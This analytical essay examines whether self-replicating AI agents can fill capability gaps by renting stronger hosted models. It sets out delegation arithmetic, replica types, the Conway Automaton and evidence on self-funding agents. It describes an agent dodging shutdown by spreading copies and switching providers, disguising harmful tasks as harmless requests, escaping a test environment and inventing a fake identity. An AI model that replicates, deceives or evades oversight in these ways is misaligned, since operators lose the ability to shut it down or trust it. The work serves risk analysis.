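# Replicating AI agents that call stronger hosted models to fill their capability gaps

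## Replicating agents, downloadable models and rented models

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. The model reads a description of the task and of what has happened so far, picks an action such as running a command or loading a web page, and gets the result back as more text. A replicating agent sets up working copies of itself on other machines without human help. Governments and AI companies worry about such agents because switching off one copy leaves the others running.

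A replicating agent with an internet connection can use more than one model. It can run on a small model that anyone may download, and pay a company for answers from a much stronger one whenever a subtask is too hard. The danger is usually judged by testing what the agent's own model can do. If renting a stronger model works well, a test of the small model alone understates what the agent can do, and so does any capability threshold (a level of measured ability at which a developer or government has said that stronger precautions apply) based on that test. The danger would depend instead on whether the agent can get access to the stronger model, how carefully the company checks who its customers are, and how reliably it catches misuse. How far this is true depends on what an agent is made of and what a copy of one needs.

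### The parts of an agent

The weights are the numbers that training produced. A 27-billion-parameter model has 27 billion of them, and running it requires holding them in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU), a chip that does the arithmetic quickly.

A model alone only turns text into text. The harness is the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a loop in which it can act. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an experimental worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and used a language model to plan its attacks. Its harness had a core that reasons over observations, a memory module, and a module of tools for working on other machines.

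The prompt and memory are text. In OpenClaw, for example, an open-source harness that became very popular in early 2026, the agent's operating instructions, persona, notes on the user and long-term memory are text files in one folder, while configuration, credentials and session records are in another, according to OpenClaw's *Agent workspace*. The harness first combines the relevant files into one long message and sends it to the model. freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that the model has no access to the agent's history or abilities beyond what the harness puts in that message. Because the agent's continuity lies in its files, a different model can take over at the next request.

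Credentials are the passwords and keys that give the agent access to services such as a cloud host or an email account. The agent spends money on machines and, if it rents a model, on each request it sends.

An agent can use either an open-weight model or a hosted model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A hosted model runs on a company's servers, and customers can use it only by sending it requests. Programs send these requests through an interface called an API, and the company usually ties them to an account and a secret key. Below, an agent's "own model" means the model whose weights it holds and runs on machines it controls. For most agents this will be an open-weight model, because companies that sell hosted models keep the weights private.

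A company that hosts its model can protect it after release with safeguards such as refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans, and can repair a weakness once someone finds it. It loses most of this control if it releases the model's weights. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tried to get past the safeguards on both hosted and open-weight models. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, basic techniques cheaply remove the refusals trained into an open-weight model, users can disable any monitoring that came with it, and the developer can no longer patch copies on other people's machines.

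### Two kinds of replica

Researchers disagree about what must reach the new machine for the result to count as a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the agent to deploy a complete, functional replica, including its model weights, application code and runtime environment. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the research group Palisade likewise list the weights, harness and prompt as the parts to copy. An agent on a hosted model cannot replicate by this strict standard, because it cannot access its own weights. In their replication experiment, hosted models had to install an open-weight model in their own place.

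*Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay, describes how an agent can copy itself without transferring any model weights. About 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. The harness is public, and the model belongs to someone else. In the essay's harmless example, a user tells her agent to copy itself to a cloud host. While she sleeps, the agent uses her credentials to create a server, installs the public harness there, copies its personality files across and starts the new instance. Two agents then run with the same persona and the same apparent aims.

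Each standard identifies a real kind of replica, and separate names help distinguish them. A weights-carrying replica has a model on its own machine, while a harness-and-key replica has only the software, the text files and a key to a provider's API.

| | Weights-carrying replica | Harness-and-key replica |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | On the new machine, by copying or download | None; they stay with the provider |
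| Harness | Copy or fresh download | Copy or fresh download |
| Prompt and memory | Copy | Copy |
| Credentials | For the new machine | For the new machine and for the API |
| Hardware | One or more large GPUs | Any small server |
| Running costs | GPU time | Cheap hosting, plus a fee for each request |
| Who can cut it off | Whoever controls the machine | Whoever controls the machine, or the model provider |

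The weights of the 122-billion-parameter model that Air and colleagues used take up about 119 gigabytes, more than two million times as much as the essay's 50 kilobytes. Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the text files would transfer in a fraction of a second and the weights in a little over a day. The transfer is less of an obstacle in practice, because machines in data centres have much faster connections and a replica can fetch public weights from a public site instead of from its parent.

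The hardware requirement is harder to avoid. Air and colleagues put the rental price of the two data-centre GPUs that the 122-billion-parameter model needs at $5 to $8 an hour. A 27-billion-parameter model fits on one older GPU at $1 to $2 an hour, which still comes to roughly $700 to $1,500 a month for each copy running around the clock. An agent that breaks into machines avoids the rental cost, but it has to find machines with suitable GPUs, and Air and colleagues note that few servers exposed to the internet have them. A harness-and-key replica can run almost anywhere, even on a free hosting plan, because the provider's servers do the heavy computation.

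An agent that rents its model depends on the provider's continued service, a weakness already seen in ordinary malware. Security Affairs' *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer* covers work by the security firm SentinelOne's research arm on malicious programs that call commercial language models with keys built into their code. Revoking the keys can disable such a program, and the researchers could also search for the keys to find the malware. These programs were not replicating agents, though, and they used fixed keys, whereas an agent may be able to look for a new account when it loses the old one. *Personality Self-Replicators* points out that such an agent need not rely on a single provider, since its owner or the agent itself can switch it to another company's model.

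Mixed forms are also possible. When the worm that Guan and colleagues built took over a machine with a GPU, it installed a model on it. On machines without a GPU, it installed a lighter copy of itself, which sent queries to the GPU machines the worm already controlled. These copies depended on a remote model, as a harness-and-key replica does, but no company ran that model, so there was no account to close. An agent can also carry a small model of its own and hold a key to a stronger one. The argument about the agent's own ability depends on this arrangement.

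### What an agent must do to replicate

RepliBench, a set of tests that Black and colleagues at AISI published in 2025, provides the standard breakdown of the work into four domains. Obtaining resources means getting money and computers. Exfiltrating weights means copying a model's weights from where their owner keeps them. Deploying onto compute means getting the copy to run on a new machine, and persisting means keeping it running there. The tasks AISI mentions include passing financial services' identity checks and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

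Some replicas can skip steps. An agent whose own model is open-weight doesn't need to steal the weights, because they are already public. A harness-and-key replica doesn't need the second domain at all, and deploying it only requires installing some software and copying a few files. RepliBench separates acquiring weights from the other skills, so its results remain useful for both kinds of replica.

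The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 percent on those 11. Air and colleagues report, from the original benchmark, that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 task families. Stronger models have come out since these tests.

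They are also scores for separate subtasks. RepliBench does not test the whole sequence, and AISI describes the tasks as simplified versions of real-world ones, where an agent would also have to avoid detection. Completing every stage is harder than completing any one of them. An agent that managed each of four stages 60 percent of the time would get through all four about 13 percent of the time, if it had one try at each and the failures were independent. Real agents can often try again, but an early mistake can also spoil the later stages.

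The scores were also uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the leading models did best at obtaining compute and money, and worse at replicating onto the new machine and keeping access to it. This unevenness could make outside help very valuable. Suppose an agent succeeds 90 percent of the time at each of three stages and 20 percent of the time at the fourth. It would complete all four about 15 percent of the time. If a stronger model raised the success rate at the fourth stage to 90 percent, the agent would complete all four about 66 percent of the time, with help on only one stage.

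### Occasional and full delegation

Suppose an agent's own model has 27 billion parameters. Models of that size can do a good deal of routine technical work. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter open-weight model on the researchers' own hardware completed 19 of 20 attempts at a software task under five different harnesses when it used only the command line. That was one model on one task, but it makes it reasonable to assume that the agent can rent a server, install software on it and keep it running.

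Suppose the agent tries to start a copy on a new machine, but the model server keeps crashing with an error message that does not point to the real fault. The agent cannot work out what is wrong, but it has some money and an account with a provider. It sends the error log to a hosted model, applies the fix it gets back with the diagnosis, and continues with its own model.

Delegation means sending a subtask to another model and using its answer. *The advisor strategy* (Anthropic, 2026) presents it as a product feature for Anthropic's customers, in which a cheaper model runs the task from beginning to end, calling tools and reading results, and consults the more expensive Opus model when it meets a decision it cannot reasonably solve. Anthropic advertises ability close to Opus's at a price close to the cheaper model's. The provider owns both models in this arrangement. A replicating agent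 would run the cheaper one itself but divide the work in the same way.

This is occasional delegation, and it suits work with few hard moments. Anthropic's documentation for the feature, *Advisor tool*, describes it as a weaker fit for workloads where every turn needs the stronger model's full capability. A customer with such a workload would do better to hand the whole job to the stronger model. Full delegation is the extreme case, in which the hosted model makes all the decisions and the agent's own machine only carries them out. A harness-and-key replica works this way from the start, because it has no model of its own.

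Under full delegation, the agent is about as capable as the hosted model and its harness allow, and it can do almost nothing without the hosted model. It must also pay for every step and send every step through the provider's servers. Occasional delegation costs less and reveals less to the provider, but it leaves the weaker model to do the handling, which here means noticing the gap, asking well, checking the answer and using it. In the example, the agent has to realise that it is stuck before it wastes its money on failed restarts, include the relevant part of the log in its request, and notice if the suggested repair would break something else.

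Few authors have addressed this question directly, so the positions on it come partly from work on related ones, such as how weak models use strong advisers and how criminals use commercial AI. One view is that access to a stronger model replaces the agent's own ability, so what matters is the provider's safeguards and its account verification, the checks on who a customer is. A second is that the agent's own ability still sets the limit, because a model that delegates badly gains little from access to a better one. The third is that replicating agents do not need hosted models at all. Guan and colleagues state the consequence most bluntly, calling the refusals and rate limits of commercial AI platforms "structurally irrelevant" to a worm that does not need those platforms.

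## The case that access to a stronger model replaces the agent's own ability

*Personality Self-Replicators* comes closest to making this case in print. The essay contrasts the ease of copying an agent's text files with the difficulty that current models would have in getting their own weights out of a company's systems and running them elsewhere. Other parts of the case come from work on agents that earn their own running costs and on people who misuse several models together. Put together, it has five premises:

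1. To replicate, an agent has to complete a set of subtasks.
2. Most of these are routine, and the agent's own model can do them.
3. The agent can write each hard subtask down as a request.
4. A hosted model can do what the request asks.
5. The agent can get access to a hosted model.

If all five hold, access to a stronger hosted model is the main limit on how dangerous an agent can be. Two agents running very different models of their own would pose about the same danger if both could reach the same hosted model, and a weak agent would become dangerous once it had a working account.

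### How firm the premises are

RepliBench divides replication into subtasks that few people would dispute in outline, but the difficulty may not lie in the subtasks themselves. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a paper on agents that could fund and extend their own operation, points out that an agent working over a long period builds on its own earlier outputs, so a small early mistake can spread through everything that follows. An agent might be able to do every subtask and still lose track of the plan. Keeping track of the plan is hard to delegate, because the hosted model would have to see nearly everything the agent does.

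There is good evidence that renting a server and copying files onto it is routine. *Self-replicating seedbox servers using programmable money* (2026) presents EternalSeedBox, software that copies itself onto servers it rents from a commercial marketplace with real Bitcoin. The paper contrasts it with Tierra, an older experiment in which small hand-written programs competed to copy themselves inside a computer's memory, using simulated processor time instead of money.

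Spreading to other people's machines is routine only if those machines are badly protected. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) summarises an October 2026 paper from Anthropic in which a model called GLM-5.2 reached all eight emulated Android devices on a closed test network in four of five trials. The devices had a debugging port that required no password, so Anthropic's researchers treat the result as an upper bound and add, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". An agent running on a very small model would fail at even the easy steps. Saxton put a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls some devices at home, with three rules and a list of three devices it could operate. The model kept the rules, but then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

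A request for help with a hard subtask often looks reasonable, because the difficult part of a harmful task need not look harmful. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) bases its experiments on this observation, sending the hard but harmless parts of a task to a strong model and the easy but harmful parts to a weak one. Repairing a crashed model server is an example of a hard but harmless subtask. Sceptics doubt that a weak model can tell what help it needs and use the answer.

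Whether hosted models can do the hard parts depends on the part. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, a 2026 newsletter essay, suggests that today's most advanced systems "may well" already have the abilities needed to pay for their own computing and move between providers. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This is impressive evidence of hacking ability, but as the essay notes, the agents did not copy their weights or try to obtain other computers, so the incident did not test the other abilities.

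The argument depends most on the premise about access, which is also its most disputed premise. An agent needs an account, a way to pay and a way to keep both. Qu and colleagues note that some services already sell model access for cryptocurrency, so an agent could pay without a bank account, though it would still need money.

### The arithmetic of delegation

A simple formula shows how much each premise matters. Let *p* be the agent's own chance of completing a hard step. If it delegates the step instead, its chance is

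access × (1 − refusal) × handling × *q*

Access is the chance that the agent has a working account when it needs one. Refusal is the chance that the provider's safeguards block the request. Handling is the chance that the weaker model does its part, and *q* is the chance that the hosted model solves the problem given a good request. Each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded.

Delegation beats working alone whenever this product is larger than *p*. With *p* at 0.10 and *q* at 0.90, the agent would do better alone only if failed access, refusals and poor handling removed more than eight ninths of the help. With *p* at 0.45, the threshold falls to half. The case for access is therefore strongest for the weakest agents, provided their handling is not equally weak.

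Suppose a replication attempt has ten steps. The agent's own model has a 0.95 chance of completing each of the eight routine steps and a 0.10 chance of completing each of the two hard ones. If failures are independent and the agent cannot retry, it completes all the routine steps about 66 percent of the time and the whole sequence about 0.7 percent of the time. If it can call a hosted model that has a 0.90 chance of completing each hard step, and nothing is lost to access, refusal or handling, it completes all ten steps about 54 percent of the time. The hosted model makes success about 80 times more likely, although the agent's own model has not changed.

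Access has to be treated separately because an agent without an account lacks help on both hard steps at once. An agent with a 50 percent chance of access succeeds 54 percent of the time when it has access and 0.7 percent of the time when it doesn't, or about 27 percent overall. Putting 0.5 into the formula for each step separately would give about 13 percent, which is too low.

The lower figure applies to a different case, where every agent has an account but the provider randomly refuses half of all hard requests. On these assumptions, refusing half the requests limits agents more than shutting out half the agents, because an agent has to get past the refusals twice. Refusing requests loses some of this advantage if agents can retry, since an agent with a closed account can't make requests at all.

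With the same numbers, the agent's own ability still contributes to its success. Tripling its chance on the hard steps, from 0.10 to 0.30, raises its success without help only to 6 percent, far less than the account does. But if its chance on each routine step falls from 0.95 to 0.85, its success with full access drops from 54 to 22 percent. A defender of the importance of access can answer that the agent should then delegate the routine steps too. If the hosted model completes each of those with a chance of 0.99, success rises to about 75 percent, but this full delegation brings higher cost and exposure.

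### The Conway Automaton

One project is designed around this argument. CryptoRank reported that on 17 February 2026 Sigil Wen, who is building a company called Conway, announced "the first AI that earns its existence, self-improves, and replicates without a human". The software is open-source and anyone can run it.

The documentation for Conway Research's *Automaton* starts from the premise that agents already have the intelligence but lack permission and money: "The most intelligent system ever built cannot buy a $5 server." To address this, an automaton creates a wallet on the cryptocurrency network Ethereum when someone first starts it. It then uses the wallet to obtain an API key and begins to follow a "genesis prompt", the opening instruction its creator wrote. At every turn, the harness sends the model the agent's identity, credit balance and conversation history, and the model chooses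 the next action. The agent can run commands on a Linux machine, register web domains, move money and edit its own source code.

An automaton buys machines and model access from Conway Cloud, the company's own service, and pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies whose value follows the dollar. When the documentation was written, the available models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. An automaton is a harness-and-key agent that delegates fully, except that it buys from a middleman. It has no account with Anthropic or OpenAI, so Conway presumably holds those accounts.

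An automaton with enough credit uses a frontier model, one of the most capable on the market. When credit runs low, the harness switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. When credit is close to zero, the harness allows only minimal model use while the automaton looks for any source of income. At zero, the automaton stops.

A successful automaton can create child automatons. It sets up a new machine, puts money in the child's wallet, writes a genesis prompt for it and lets it run, without copying any model weights. The child need not be an exact copy, since it gets a new prompt and develops its own identity, but it inherits the parent's "constitution", three written rules that forbid harm, require honest work and forbid deception.

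Critics of the project disputed the idea that a wallet makes an agent independent. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, lists this idea among common misconceptions. It explains that a wallet lets an agent make payments without a person approving each one but adds no intelligence, and that whoever administers the servers can still shut the agent down. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected mainly to increasing the distance between human feedback and AI systems' actions. According to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate*, he also said that agents described as sovereign still depend heavily on centralised model providers.

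Both objections are consistent with the case for access. A wallet lets the agent buy answers from a better model, even though it doesn't improve any model's weights, and an automaton does become less able as its balance falls. The argument also implies that agents will depend on a few providers. Because of that dependence, an automaton on Conway Cloud can lose both its machine and its model through one company's decision.

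### How such agents have fared

All of this describes what the software is meant to do, and there is little independent evidence of what automatons have done. COAI Research's *Position*, a critical analysis of the project, confirms that there is a working codebase but notes that the project offers no external evaluation, behavioural benchmarks or adversarial tests. It judges that current versions probably cannot cause serious harm. Shortly after the launch, Bankless' *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, a generally sympathetic article from a cryptocurrency publication, said that Conway Cloud sold computing without identity checks, but that whether it works at any meaningful scale "is yet to be verified".

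The project had 4,524 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub about three months after its creation, according to SourcePulse's *automaton*. Stars are bookmarks that show interest in the code, but they don't show whether anyone's agent earned enough to cover its costs.

There is one first-hand account, apparently by an agent. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, Fortune Cat claims to have run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and to have about $7.61 of credit left. Even if that is accurate, the balance does not show how much of the money the agent earned, because its creator can add funds with a Conway command.

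Automatons also register in a public directory for agents, built on a standard called ERC-8004. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (2026) describes early adoption of the standard on Ethereum as many registrations but little actual operation. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?* found that about 95 percent of some 34,000 registered agents were inactive. Neither paper singles out automatons, which register on a separate network called Base, so the findings offer some evidence about the market automatons were meant to join but little about automatons themselves.

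According to Qu and colleagues, a self-funding agent's expected revenue over a period must at least cover what it spends on running models, outside tools and APIs, servers, transaction fees, and failed attempts. To survive as a population, the agents must also start new copies faster than others take the old ones down. The agents must meet both conditions continuously, so buying access once is not enough.

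They report "limited evidence" that agents can meet the first condition for long. Their most encouraging example is an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and made about $200 in a week, according to its builder's LinkedIn post. Some systems advertise running costs of around a dollar an hour, or $168 for a week of continuous use. The $200 would just about cover that, before other expenses and only if the agent could repeat the result every week. As evidence on the other side, they cite the Remote Labor Index, a test built on real freelance projects, of which the best agents completed about 2.5 percent. That result dates from 2025 and models have improved a great deal since, so it is a poor guide to what a frontier model could earn now.

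More recent examples are small and mostly anecdotal:

- In Bronsdon (2026), in *I Paid an AI Agent $8 to Write About its ‘Life’*, the agents run on a platform called iLands and email people to ask for paid work that would fund their use of models. Bronsdon got in touch out of curiosity and paid one of them $8, which is real income but perhaps not a market that will last once the novelty goes.
- Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* gives a second-hand account of a Japanese project in which six agents received $600 each and no instructions. Five ran out of money. The sixth was still running after five months, having looked for paid software fixes, bid for jobs and sold books. An agent that spent less than $4 a day could have lasted that long without earning anything, so its survival alone does not show that it broke even.
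- Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes two agents with a mailbox, a Bitcoin wallet and orders to make money before they ran out of tokens, the units in which models process text. Neither earned anything. The one with the larger budget invented a name, an address and a work history for a job site, and submitted five answers for a possible $10 tip that it never received. A second model was making up the websites' replies, and both agents suspected as much, so the test reveals little about what they would earn from real customers.

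None of these accounts shows an agent that reliably covered its costs and then paid for a child out of its earnings. This counts against the makers' premise that agents lack only money and permission, because earning money is itself a subtask, and apparently a hard one. The accounts are compatible with AISI's finding that leading models did best at obtaining compute and money, since AISI scored short, simplified tasks rather than weeks of profitable work.

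The case for access still holds in a narrower form, because some agents can get money without earning it honestly, the step at which most honest agents have failed. A creator who wants the agent to spread can fund it, or the agent can steal. *On the Loose* expects many self-funding agents to turn to crime, because so many agents would compete for ordinary online work that it would pay only enough to keep them running.

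### What a new hosted model changes

If the hosted model does the hard steps, its improvements also benefit the agents that use it. In the earlier ten-step example, if the hosted model available this spring has a 0.60 chance of completing each hard step, an agent with full access succeeds about 24 percent of the time. If the provider releases a model in the autumn that raises that chance to 0.90, the same agent succeeds 54 percent of the time. Nobody has to retrain the agent or rewrite its harness. At most, someone has to change the model name in a settings file, which an agent able to edit its own files could do without help.

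The change applies to every agent that can reach the new model, including agents that testers judged harmless months earlier. Jones and colleagues draw a similar lesson from their misuse experiments, in which success generally rose with a stronger frontier model. They recommend that developers keep testing combinations of models after release, because any new model could create new risks.

But a more capable hosted model can also make the agent less likely to succeed. The formula multiplies the model's ability by the chance that it does not refuse, and a provider can release a more capable model with stricter safeguards. If the new model completes 90 percent of the hard steps it attempts but blocks 40 percent of the agent's requests, the agent's chance on each step is 54 percent, down from 60 percent with an older model that blocked none. The agent could keep using the older model only while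 a provider still offered it.

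## The case that the agent's own ability still sets the limit

An agent with an account, money and a willing provider gains little from a stronger model unless its own model can use the help. For each request, the agent has to notice that it is stuck, choose what to ask, supply the right context, judge whether the answer is right, and carry it out. It also has to keep pursuing the same goal over weeks.

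On this view, a model that is too weak for the hard steps is often too weak to get good help with them. Very little of the evidence concerns replication. Most of it comes from systems that pair a cheap model with an expensive one, and from tests of how well models judge their own work and each other's.

### What poor handling costs

In the earlier ten-step example, an agent that handled its requests perfectly completed the whole sequence about 54 percent of the time. If the agent handles requests correctly only 60 percent of the time, its chance of completing each of the two hard steps falls from 0.90 to 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.54, and its chance of completing the whole sequence falls to about 19 percent.

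An agent that did each of the five tasks correctly 90 percent of the time would get all five right only 59 percent of the time if its errors were independent, so a figure of 60 percent does not require a very clumsy agent.

A better hosted model helps little in this position. Even a flawless one would raise overall success from 19 to 24 percent. Raising the agent's handling from 60 to 90 percent, with the same hosted model, would bring overall success to 44 percent.

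The limit is strictest for gaps that the agent misses. Let *n* be the chance that it notices it needs help on a hard step. When it doesn't notice, it tries the step itself and succeeds with its own chance *p*. If the rest of the handling goes well, its chance on the step is

*n* × *q* + (1 − *n*) × *p*

The hosted model's ability, *q*, matters only when the agent calls the model. With *n* at 0.6 and *p* at 0.10, the agent has only a 0.64 chance of succeeding on each hard step, even if the hosted model is perfect.

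### Noticing the gap

A crashed server produces an error message that is hard to miss. But if the agent forgets to set a new copy to restart when the machine reboots, the copy still runs at first, so nothing prompts the agent to ask for help, and the copy disappears at the next reboot.

Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Your Advisor*, studied when a weaker model consults a stronger one during software repairs. The weaker model solved 18 percent of the tasks alone and the stronger one 62 percent. When the weaker model decided when to consult, it made only 0.41 requests per task, mostly in the final third of the work, and solved 29 percent. When a separate controller that had learned when to ask made 2.8 requests per task, the same two models solved 48 percent. With requests almost as frequent but randomly timed, they solved 28 percent, so timing mattered a great deal.

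Stronger models have this weakness too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three frontier models estimated how likely coding agents built on the same models were to succeed at 100 difficult tasks. After reviewing the finished work, the most overconfident model put the chance of success at 77 percent on average, while the true rate was 22 percent. Two of the models usually lowered their estimates as the work went on, but by about as much on successes as on failures, so the drop was a poor guide to when an agent needed help. The reviewing models could read the code but not run it, and a real agent could learn more by running tests.

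However, agents that can run their work do not always check the results. In one run in *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI agents on research problems, the agent said its pipeline was in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline it was trying to beat had scored 3,395.

A model's size is a poor predictor of when it asks for help. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) had eight models choose between acting on their own prediction and passing the decision to a human. A 9-billion-parameter model preferred to act once its predictions were about 56 percent accurate, while a much larger model from the same family preferred to act only at 81 percent. In other families, the larger model was more willing to act. Across all models and conditions, models overestimated their accuracy in 66 percent of cases.

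In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) calculates that an agent at the end of a task should ask a hosted model for help if its estimated chance of being right is below *q* − *c*/*L*, where *q* is the hosted model's chance of being right, *c* is the cost of asking and *L* is the loss from a wrong result. If the hosted model is right 90 percent of the time and asking costs a tenth as much as an error, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 80 percent sure. A perfect hosted model would raise that threshold to 90 percent. A better hosted model can therefore prompt some extra requests, but an agent that is 95 percent sure of a wrong repair still won't ask. Shaikh identifies such "confidently wrong" predictions as the main obstacle, based on a mathematical model, a simulation and one small test with two coding models.

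The agent can ask for help at fixed moments instead of relying on its own judgement about when to ask. Anthropic found that a short reminder to consult the advisor raised the success rate of its small Haiku 4.5 model by about 7 percentage points. But when a model normally asked later, an early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, because the model asked before it had gathered enough information.

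Sowietzki and colleagues' controller is also only a small table covering 24 situations. A replicating agent could carry something similar in its harness and pass it on to every copy, which weakens the claim that noticing the need for help depends on the agent's own model. But the controller learned from practice tasks with known outcomes, and it worked best where the tasks resembled each other. On a more varied set of command-line tasks, it solved no more tasks than a simple rule that asked for help at the start, at the end and when progress stalled. Replication is probably closer to the varied set.

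### Asking the right question with the right context

An agent that has noticed a failure may still ask the stronger model about the wrong thing. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that being able to check a finished result does not guarantee being able to find the step that went wrong. In its example, a program can quickly check a complete solution to a logic puzzle, but no known method can always tell quickly whether a half-finished solution can still be completed correctly.

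A replicating agent can easily test whether a new copy responds. If the copy doesn't respond, the cause could be a driver, a network setting or a damaged download. An agent that wrongly assumes the network is at fault and asks a stronger model about it will get sound network advice that doesn't fix the copy.

The agent's request also has to include the facts the hosted model needs. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) describes an advisor model that had no access to a database's structure and had to infer it from the user's question. The agent had been getting that same inference wrong, and the advisor achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) found in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* that the information an agent received affected its results on scientific tasks more than the size of its model or the time it had. They did not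 test requests to a second model, but there is no obvious reason a hosted model would need good information less.

The agent can hand over both tasks if the stronger model receives the full transcript. When the weaker model calls Anthropic's advisor tool, it sends an empty request, and the server gives the stronger model the instructions, earlier steps, tool results and the rest of the transcript. The stronger model then works out what the problem is. *AgentCollab* (2026) also transfers control. When the small model reports that it is no longer making progress, a large model takes over for a limited number of steps and re-examines the work so far. In both designs, the small model still has to signal that it needs help.

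### Judging the answer

A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check each other's answers. On mathematics problems, one 72-billion-parameter model rejected 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a much stronger model's. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while a strong model's wrong answer is often consistent throughout. Models that solved problems better were generally better at checking answers too, except on the hardest problems, where greater ability helped little.

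Checking can fail even when the checker has the relevant fact. In an example from *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026), a checker copied the condition that a girl earns money only after her first four lawn mowings, then approved a solution that counted earnings from those four as well.

Poor checking may nevertheless lower a replicating agent's success rate only slightly. If the hosted model is right 90 percent of the time, an agent that accepts every answer succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the agent catches 17 percent of the wrong answers, never rejects a right one and asks once more after each rejection, its success rate rises to about 92 percent. Catching 68 percent would raise it to about 96 percent. Failing to notice a capability gap does far more harm than failing to notice a wrong answer, as long as the hosted model is usually right and its wrong answers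 do no lasting damage, such as erasing the agent's files.

A weak checker may be good enough for other reasons too. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that models judged the steps of their own mathematical solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps, so a checker may not need to be as capable as the solver. Many steps in replication also have a practical test, such as whether the new copy answers a message. Wiedmann and colleagues found that telling agents to verify their work changed their behaviour little, whereas giving them a dedicated verification tool changed it substantially. The person who writes the harness can supply such a tool.

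The agent can also pass doubtful answers to a second strong model. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) analyses such a rule, where a weak checker accepts answers that look clearly right, rejects those that look clearly wrong and sends the rest to a stronger checker. The rule helps little if the weak checker's scores carry no information about which answers are wrong.

### Carrying out the answer and keeping the goal

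A weaker model can receive relevant advice and still fail because it does not act on it. After Sowietzki and colleagues improved the timing of requests, this became the main cause of 58 percent of the remaining failures on software repairs. The problem was much smaller in customer-service tasks.

Models can also make mistakes when following a correct plan. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each, and told them at every turn which word's number to add to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first addition right, but within 15 turns even the best of them, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. Smaller models failed sooner, and errors earlier in the conversation made new ones more likely. Models that reason in writing before they answer largely avoided this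 last effect and could carry out far longer tasks. Some small open-weight models can now reason this way, so this weakness may be shrinking.

The form of the advice also matters. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* found that small models gained more from specific instructions than from general guidance, possibly because they could not identify when the guidance applied. *LEAD* (2026) found that breaking a long task into isolated steps made its execution more reliable. A hosted model could therefore handle most of the task by supplying exact commands in small steps. But to write them, it needs details of the machine and of what has already happened there.

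Keeping the goal over weeks is the function with the least evidence, and the nearest studies cover much shorter tasks. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that agents that chose one step at a time made small early errors and rarely recovered, even in fully predictable environments. Looking ahead before each choice helped a great deal. In Karmakar and Chatterjee's *AgentFloor* (2026), GPT-5 had its clearest lead over small open-weight models in long planning under lasting constraints, though GPT-5 usually failed at it too.

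A replicating agent has some protection against losing track of its goal, because the harness can reload the goal from a text file at every turn. It is harder for the agent to judge whether its current work still serves that goal. It might spend days earning money for a new server and never start the copy. It could ask a hosted model to review its progress every day, but it would have to give the model the goal and a fair account of its work.

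### The reply from full delegation

The strongest reply is that, even if nearly all of this is right, the agent can hand the remaining work to the hosted model too. With full delegation, no weak model has to notice a gap, write a question or judge an answer. In the running example, full delegation succeeded about 75 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the agent with poor handling.

Partial results point in the same direction. In *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao and colleagues, 2025), an 8-billion-parameter model's score on very hard exam questions rose from 4.7 to 30.6 percent when it could call stronger models, largely because it passed so much of the work to GPT-5. A 70-billion-parameter model with the same access reached only 19.7 percent. A small model can apparently do well by handing over nearly everything. Exam questions suit this approach because each one comes with its context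 already written out.

The reply succeeds as an argument about ability. It means that the weak model's own failings hardly matter, though handling is still imperfect because hosted models are also overconfident, as Kaddour and colleagues showed.

### What the provider sees

Besides costing money, full delegation makes the agent easier to detect. An agent that delegates every step sends the provider a full record as it works, showing that it rents machines, installs copies of itself on them and plans to make more. That record gives the provider its best chance to recognise the activity and close the account, whereas a single question about a crashed model server looks like ordinary technical support. Providers may or may not be able to use that chance, especially if doing so requires connecting many separate requests.

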